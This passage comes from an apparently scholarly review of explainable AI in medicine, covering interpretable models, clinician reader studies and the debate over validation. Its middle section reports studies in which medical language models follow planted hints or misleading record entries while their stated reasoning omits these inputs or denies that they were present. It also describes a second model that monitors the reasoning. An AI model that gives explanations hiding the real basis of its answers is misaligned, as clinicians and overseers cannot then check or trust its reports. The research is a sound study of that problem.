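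Eight medical professionals, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, tested the system. None of them were EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. Half were to start with the help and half without. With the help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and everyone improved. The proportion of seizures they recognised rose from 45% to 65%.

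We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the explanations, because the screen showed the network's prediction next to a prototype and no group saw the prediction alone. According to a Duke University press release published by Medical Xpress (2024), these users did better than users of a similar black box in an earlier study, but different people and conditions could account for the difference. The samples were also easier than those in a hospital, because the researchers chose ones on which experts largely agreed.

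### Accuracy on tables

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with standard methods on two tasks. The second was predicting, from 3,956 inputs, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
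| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Readable models performed best on pneumonia. On the second task, the additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M) practically tied with boosted trees, an ensemble built from small corrections. Logistic regression did noticeably worse, so Rudin's claim depends on which readable model the developers choose. Some of the regression's deficit on pneumonia probably came from its inputs, because doctors had divided values such as age into ranges for it. When the team gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

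Shorter models can be less accurate. Without the restrictions, the seizure regression used 21 variables and had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for the shorter model. In 1,000 pairs of one patient with a seizure and one without, the longer model would rank about 18 more pairs correctly. Struck and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy so that clinicians could add up the score by hand. A hospital that calculates scores automatically from its records would have less reason to accept it.

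These results support Rudin for tables with meaningful columns, but Caruana and Lou helped develop the additive method they tested, and Rudin helped develop 2HELPS2B. The comparisons also date from 2015 and 2017, so they don't include newer methods for tables. Imrie and colleagues take the middle position that black boxes sometimes predict better, but far from always.

### Accuracy on images, signals and text

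A single pixel or voltage has no clinical meaning, so a curve for each one would be useless. Imrie and colleagues note that black boxes have become the standard choice for images and text. Rudin argues, however, that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy.

The EEG study supports her view. Its prototype network had a higher AUC than a leading black-box model for most of the patterns and about the same AUC for the rest.

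| | Prototype network | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Repeating discharges, one side | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Repeating discharges, both sides | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, one side | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, both sides | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |

However, Barnett and colleagues started with the weights of an earlier black box for the same task when they trained their feature extractor. The comparison therefore suggests that adding prototypes did no harm, but it doesn't show that a readable network would perform as well without starting from a black box. On 1,500 samples from another Boston hospital, the prototype network's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85, so a readable last step didn't prevent the usual drop in performance at a new site.

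MedicalPatchNet is similarly readable. Its map shows a radiologist how much each patch of an X-ray contributed to the prediction, but not what in the patch produced its score. For images and signals, then, developers can make a model's final steps readable, but the step that turns raw data into features remains opaque.

Free text is harder still, because a points score can use a doctor's notes only after someone has turned them into named findings. The data on returning patients, for example, included summaries of doctors' notes as inputs. If a language model writes the summaries, its mistakes enter the score as facts, and readers can't detect them from the readable part of the model.

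### When readable models mislead

An additive model's curves describe exactly what the model calculates, but the Rashomon effect applies to them too. The pneumonia model includes blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which both rise when the kidneys fail. If the software attributed most of the associated risk to urea nitrogen, the creatinine curve would be nearly flat until the developers removed urea nitrogen and retrained the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves can change this way whenever developers add or remove inputs, and they advise against interpreting the curves as causal effects.

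Additive models can also be too large to read easily. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which an expert could scroll through in one sitting, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms for each patient and reading those that contribute most. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, the top six terms include 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. This seems a reasonable account of why the patient might return.

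But the six terms add only about 1.5 to the patient's log odds, and raising the risk from the average of 9% to 93% takes nearly 5, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms that aren't on the list. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but this is still far more than a doctor could weigh up during a ward round.

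## Can a medical language model explain its own answers?

A large language model gives reasons in ordinary sentences when asked, whereas a clinician has to interpret a heatmap or a row of SHAP bars. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* presents step-by-step reasoning as a route to explainable AI in medicine, because clinicians can scrutinise the steps and come to trust the recommendation.

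A medical language model generates the reasons for its answers in the same way as any other text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the reasons describe the calculations behind an earlier answer. If the answer comes first, the written reasons can't have influenced it. Developers can instead prompt the model to write its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model then calculates the answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect it. But that text also includes the question, and the model may get the answer mostly from that.

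### What a clinician can check

A clinician can ask whether a model's stated reasoning is medically sound, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the model actually used it to reach the answer. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a woman has a fever, a cough and crackles at the base of one lung. Her record also contains the line "Diagnosis: pneumonia", which a colleague copied from an earlier note. Her doctor pastes the record into a language model, which answers "pneumonia", lists the fever, cough and crackles as reasons, and cites a guideline that names them as typical signs. The reasoning is sound, but the copied line determined the answer. When the doctor deletes that line and runs the model again, the answer becomes "bronchitis". When she changes the line to "heart failure", the model answers "heart failure" and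 lists the cough and crackles as signs of that. None of the explanations mentions the copied line.

If a model copies a pneumonia diagnosis from a patient's record and its explanation leaves this out, the omission does that patient no harm if an X-ray confirms the diagnosis. It does matter if the doctor treats the model as a second opinion, because the model's answer only repeats the earlier diagnosis. It also matters for the next patient, whose copied diagnosis may be wrong, and for a developer who must decide whether the model will work on records that don't already contain the diagnosis.

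An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to a doctor, who can read it and judge whether the reasoning is sound. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help physicians judge whether a model's output was correct. Patients are probably less able to make this judgment. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three models' replies to 30 patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

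To check a source that a model cites, a doctor has to find out whether it exists, whether it contains the claim and whether it covers patients like hers. A model that writes a reference without looking anything up may cite a source that doesn't exist. Some systems first search for documents and add them to the prompt, but the model can still cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, caution that fluent outputs may give little insight into where their content came from. Even an accurate citation doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. To find out, someone would have to remove the document, or swap it for one with the opposite conclusion, and run the model again.

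### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023. They showed that biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

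In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some outputs stated that the question contained no hint. Young has since tested 12 models with freely available parameters on 498 general and scientific questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The figures depend on who or what judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. When Young classified the same outputs in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

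The medical results vary just as widely. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,804 multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and a supposed clinical guideline. On a measure of whether a model's reasoning mentions the hints that changed its answers, GPT-4o scored 20% to 30%, while QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, scored up to 84%.

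Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the prompt ended with a hint that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow an explicit hint. Their failure to mention it is more worrying, because a reader would have no reason to suspect the answer.

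A misleading sentence in a medical record is a more realistic problem, since staff may copy a diagnostic error from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 exam questions. The sentence either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that this option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they counted how often the visible answer did not mention the added sentence.

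| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer left out the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer left out the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than the false evidence did, and their visible answers were less likely to mention it. Of the visible answers that left it out, 61% to 88% gave the wrong option. The effect also depended on the assertion's stated source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option more often by 71 percentage points when the assertion came from an authority, but by only four when the same assertion came from the patient. A senior colleague's mistaken suspicion in a record may therefore be more dangerous than the patient's own guess.

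R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b also show the reasoning they generate before the visible answer. This reasoning left out the added sentence only 2% to 19% of the time. A second model given gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning detected 78% of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones. Given only the visible answers, it detected at most 32%. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote some of the second model's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it detected 46%. A hospital that uses GPT-5.4 can't run this check, because OpenAI withholds the full reasoning.

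### Changing the patient or the reasoning

Researchers can change a fact about the patient instead of planting a hint. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed ages, reversed findings and swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, and its reasoning was still about the acute form.

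Across 11 open models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning didn't mention the edit in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. Good reasoning may also leave out a detail that makes no difference. The roughly 17% of cases where the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit are a clearer sign of poor fidelity.

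Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting a step or replacing a key word, and let the model continue. For 11 of the 14 models in this test, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the open models also typically did about as well without any written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. They note that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning may still describe the real reasons correctly. Most of the models were small or several years old, so the results may not hold for current commercial ones.

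Afolabi and colleagues asked their three commercial models to quote the phrase in the question that each step relied on. They then blacked out one phrase at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They take this as likely evidence that the models produced the reasons after choosing their answers. But an exam question often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis. A model could rely on all of them and still give the same answer after losing one, which is also why occlusion can miss evidence.

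They also report that removing phrases corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. The models originally answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so this comparison is based on very few wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly when phrases were missing, as we would expect if the phrases mattered a little.

Other results suggest that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested two models that answer questions about radiology images. They changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as the presence or size of a finding, and made the model continue as if it had written the altered text. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% and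 55.9%. Both models were least likely to follow the edit when it swapped left and right.

These results may differ from Xu and colleagues' because the tasks differ. For a yes/no question about an image, the reasoning often states the finding being asked about, so changing it almost determines the answer. In a written exam question, the model can reread the original facts. Even when the reasoning determines the answer, the finding it relies on may have come from a hidden shortcut.

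### When the explanation leaves something out

Hint tests count an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such an explanation may only be incomplete, since a few sentences can't include everything that influenced a large network. They generated many explanations for each non-medical question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, generating more explanations hardly raised that chance.

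They also found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad saw the same effect in medicine. They took 40 of R1-14B's chains of thought that had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence added to the question. They cut each one off at various points and attached the beginning to the original question, without that sentence. When the sentence had given false evidence, about a third of the reasoning was typically enough to make the planted answer as likely as not. When it had been a bare assertion, this took almost three quarters.

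Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make every step of an explanation false. But a doctor usually sees one explanation, not 16, and she needs to know whether the answer would have been different without the copied diagnosis. An explanation that omits this is inadequate, even if everything in it is true.

All the medical tests here use exam or image questions with short answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that medicine still lacks a fidelity test for free-text reasoning about a patient over time, which is closer to how a doctor would use a medical language model.

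### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal values, or activations, can look for its reasons there instead of relying on its text. The difficulty is that a single unit usually takes part in many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns into features that people can name. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

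f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ results in fewer active features but less accurate rebuilt activations.

Researchers then collect the texts or images that activate each feature most strongly and look for something they share. In a model that reads clinical notes, one feature might respond to fever and another to a diagnosis already recorded in the note. In a radiology model, a feature might respond to fluid around the lung or a pacemaker, and in a pathology model, to dividing cells or one laboratory's stain. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance, so it could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

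A feature can be active without affecting the answer. To test the "diagnosis already written down" feature in the case of the woman with the copied diagnosis, researchers could set it to zero and run the model again. If the answer changed from "pneumonia" to "bronchitis", they would have evidence that the feature influenced the original answer, whatever the written explanation contained.

The name of a feature is also a person's interpretation. A feature called "fluid" might also respond to a certain scanner, like a leaky concept in a concept bottleneck model. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so the real reason for an answer may lie in the part it fails to reconstruct. Another training run may divide the same activations into different features.

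Researchers would therefore have to show that changing a feature changes the model's answers in the way its name would lead them to expect, both on the examples used to name it and on patients from other hospitals. A hospital can commission these tests for a model whose parameters it can download, but it has to rely on the company to test a closed commercial model.

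## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation is useful to a clinician if it helps her accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice, even if she doesn't understand everything inside the model. Many researchers never test whether their explanations do this. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 274 healthcare papers that had passed an initial screening for user studies, and found that 84 of them contained no evaluation with users.

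### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Some experiments compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each judged ten real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. The predictions alone might have produced the whole gain. The EEG reader study of the prototype network had the same weakness.

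To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without it. They also have to score the cases with correct advice separately from those with wrong advice. Suppose an experiment gave these results for clinicians' accuracy:

| | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 85% | 60% |
| Prediction and explanation | 90% | 45% |

Here the explanation makes both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive. It raises clinicians' accuracy from 82.5% to 85.5% if the AI is right for 90% of patients, but lowers it from 75% to 72% if the AI is right for only 60%. The explanation lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right for less than 75% of patients, so a hospital where the model performs worse than it did in the experiment could lose the benefit.

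*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice in its experiment, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Its results therefore can't show whether the explanations would also have persuaded clinicians to follow incorrect advice.

### Deliberately biased advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of both good and bad AI advice on 457 American clinicians. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some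 predictions came from systematically biased models.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. This figure includes the effect of the predictions, so it overstates what the explanations added. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

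The explanations did point to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Heatmaps helped researchers find the text-marker shortcut in the COVID-19 classifiers, but those researchers could look at many images and swap the markers to test their suspicion. A clinician with one patient can't do this, and may assume that a patch of colour over a bone just means the heatmap is imprecise. The participants in the Michigan study were also reading descriptions in a survey, so they may have checked the advice less carefully than they would for a real patient.

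This problem is called over-reliance, which means accepting an algorithm's advice when it is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe another test, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numbers reduced over-reliance. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result, and more faithful heatmaps might not solve the problem either.

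### Small gains for skin and brain images

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest benefits of explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists each classified 16 magnified images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first seeing only the AI's diagnosis. They then saw the same images again with the diagnosis, a written description of the features behind it and the region where those features appeared. The system had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations used familiar terms.

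Dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI alone to 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of melanomas and the proportion of moles that a dermatologist classified correctly. The increase was statistically significant, but over 16 images it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant.

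The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the studies they cite are about radiology. Dermatologists might also do better in the second round because they have had more practice with the task, even if they don't remember the images. A fairer design would have had half the dermatologists start with the explanations. The mix of lesions was also unrepresentative, since half were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign.

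An earlier experiment by the same group found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. It showed participants every feature the system had detected, including low-confidence ones, while the newer experiment showed only the feature with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues think the longer list may have confused people, but the newer system was also more accurate and the participants had fewer other questions to answer.

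In another experiment that Ud Din and colleagues review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions, one after the other.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. Adding the heatmaps accounted for the other 0.8, which was not a significant rise. When the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Comparing the heatmap condition only with no AI would have made the explanation seem far more valuable than it was.

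Adding detail to an AI's output can make clinicians less accurate. When 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, their accuracy was highest with the simplest AI display and fell as the researchers added confidence scores and marked the tumour's location. The clinicians also found the more detailed displays harder to understand. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly.

### In a working emergency department

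These experiments took place away from patients. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps in real time while they read chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The physicians saw the prediction and heatmap together, so the study can't show whether a different explanation would have helped. They could also examine their patients and order other tests, so the AI may have had little to add. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites similar experience elsewhere, in which clinicians rejected a system's recommendation when it conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

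However, the emergency department is only one setting, and a study across three medical centres reported significantly better diagnoses with an explainable system. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that the specialty, the setting and the design of the explanation may account for the differing results.

### What the reviews add

A 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues included 45 studies of AI-assisted decisions in medicine, each with at least 30 participants. Explanations were a factor in 19 of them. Another 2026 review, by Ud Din and colleagues, included 51 imaging studies and set no minimum number of participants. The table shows how many results in each review went in each direction.

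| Review and outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues: performance | 13 | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues: trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Ud Din and colleagues: decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues: trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues: safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

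The imaging review looks much more favourable, but this is partly because of how it counts. It lists the neurosurgeon study as a positive result for decisions, comparing the 88.5% accuracy with the 82.5% that the surgeons achieved without AI. Its studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Small studies give erratic results, and researchers may be less likely to publish the ones that find nothing. The review rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias and about 30 as having a high risk. (Its counts for the three risk levels add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.)

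The five positive results for performance in the other review also need care, because in two of those studies clinicians did better overall with explanations but were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, as in the made-up example above. A third study found the same harm without an overall improvement. In two other studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or understanding of the AI, as a good explanation of a mistake should. The same type of software can therefore help clinicians notice errors in one experiment and hide errors in another.

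Neither review shows conclusively which kind of explanation works best. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explaining the individual decision worked better than describing the model's architecture and overall performance, leading to better diagnoses in one study and more agreement with the AI in the other. But two studies that compared different ways of explaining individual decisions found no difference in performance.

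Ud Din and colleagues favour explanations based on examples, including counterfactuals. The study they consider the most rigorous, *GANterfactual*, randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another heatmap method. The counterfactual group scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence about radiologists, who already know what pneumonia looks like.

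### Why trust is easier to raise than accuracy

The counts in the table show no large gap between trust and performance, but the gap is clearer within single experiments and among the better heatmap studies. Participants in a survey of 97 clinicians and a study of 31 geneticists rated heatmaps highly. When the neurosurgeons and emergency physicians made diagnoses, heatmaps brought no measurable benefit.

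An explanation can raise a trust rating for every case, but it improves accuracy only when it changes a wrong decision into a right one, and there may be few chances to do that. In the eye-tracking data from the melanoma experiment, dermatologists agreed with the AI in 644 of 753 cases before they saw explanations and in 658 with explanations.

The explanation must also look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right for 80 of 100 patients, and its explanation looks convincing for 90% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 72 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones would have convincing explanations. A convincing explanation would raise the chance that the prediction is right only from 80% to 82%, although it might raise a clinician's confidence much more. A heatmap that colours the lungs whether or not the patient has pneumonia has this problem.

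Presentation can also affect trust on its own. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, with diagnoses from a conversational AI. They presented the reasons for the diagnoses in four formats, all containing the same medical evidence.

| Format | Accuracy | Time | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
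| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

Participants trusted highlighted text the most and tables the least, a difference of more than one point on a five-point scale. They were about equally accurate with both, and the differences in accuracy across formats were not significant. Those who preferred highlighted text said that it was familiar from other conversational AI and kept the full clinical context.

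The experiment can't show whether explanations helped, because every participant received one in every condition. The task was also too easy to reveal much about accuracy, since participants chose from three diagnoses and were nearly always right. But the experiment does show that developers could raise trust considerably by changing the layout of an explanation.

People may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated their understanding of the AI's outputs. Asking clinicians whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it.

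### Trusting too much and too little

Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, in which clinicians accept only the advice that deserves it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. They measured reliance by having 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions before and after AI advice.

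| First answer and AI advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

They gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions, which matches the 1% rise in their accuracy. Their main problem was under-reliance, since they passed up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. If an explanation had made them twice as likely to switch, both when switching corrected a mistake and when it introduced one, their net gain would have doubled to 114. Judged by overall accuracy, the explanation would have looked like a success, even though they would have given up 164 correct diagnoses instead of 82.

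Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found the opposite tendency. They showed ten clinicians in Pavia predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital, with three kinds of explanation. Each clinician saw five correct predictions and five wrong ones, and on average they agreed with 86%. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Their favourite explanation was SHAP, because it was simple. Bergomi and colleagues warn of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates trust that the advice doesn't deserve.

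Other features of the study may have contributed to the high agreement. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have encouraged them to trust the incorrect ones that followed. Because the study had no comparison without explanations, it shows that explanations failed to prevent over-reliance, but not that they caused it.

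Users can be right to trust an AI less after working with it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers an AI's heatmaps and diagnoses for X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right for only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed a fracture or other abnormality. Participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning. They had good reason to, but a developer who judged the system by trust ratings alone would count this as a failure.

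### Designs that prompt a second look

Clinicians have to examine an AI's advice critically to catch its mistakes. The dermatologists in the melanoma experiment looked harder when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points on the screen when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. But clinicians who agree with mistaken advice have no disagreement to prompt them to look harder.

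Ud Din and colleagues report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that physicians paid no more attention to an AI's explanations when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. The physicians examined six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis and decided on fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure.

Some researchers therefore build the prompt into the display. In a "judicial" design, the clinician sees evidence for and against a diagnosis, as a judge hears both sides of a case. For a shadow on a lung X-ray, the screen might list the features that suggest pneumonia next to those that suggest fluid from heart failure, and the clinician has to weigh them before deciding. Compared with showing a single prediction, this design improved accuracy in a test with ten clinicians and matched their trust more closely to the quality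 of the advice.

A "frictional" design deliberately makes it harder to accept the software's answer without thinking. One version showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap over the image. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. Of the six safety studies in the imaging review, only this one and one other had positive results, and both were designed to reduce over-reliance on the software.

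Ud Din and colleagues think examples work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a coloured region. This is plausible, but 26 participants across two studies are not enough to establish it. The review also describes a study in which explanations based on prototypes, another kind of example, increased six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Examples alone may therefore not be enough, especially if all of them support the AI's answer.

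Showing clinicians the AI's level of certainty might also help them decide when to look again. In one study that Jackson and colleagues review, this information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In another, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help non-experts.

A second look also takes time. If an AI is right for nine patients in ten, a display that slows down every decision makes clinicians re-examine nine correct answers for each wrong one. Developers could save clinicians time by asking for a second look only when the model is uncertain, but clinicians would then get no prompt when a shortcut leads the model to a confident mistake.

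## Is validation enough without explanation?

Explanations improve clinicians' decisions only some of the time, so a hospital might decide to do without them and rely on a model's test results. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using an algorithm's output if the algorithm has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. Holm defends the Explanation View, which holds that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if the clinician also gets an explanation that makes clear why the model produced it. The two views conflict when a model has passed its tests but nobody can explain it.

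### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for validation in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are justified in prescribing a drug once trials show that it works, even if nobody knows how.
2. A black box model that has passed equally strict tests is like such a drug.
3. Doctors are therefore justified in using the model even if nobody can explain its outputs.

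*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood. A plausible mechanism can also mislead them. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of dopamine. It makes patients produce more urine, so doctors used it to protect the kidneys until trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

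London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return for the lost accuracy. In *Believing in black boxes*, McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) likewise value explainability only as a means to ends such as performance and trust. They add that doctors' judgement is often just as hard to explain.

The second premise is weaker. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, but many model developers check only whether predictions match the labels. Better predictions don't necessarily help patients, as the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts suggests. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients.

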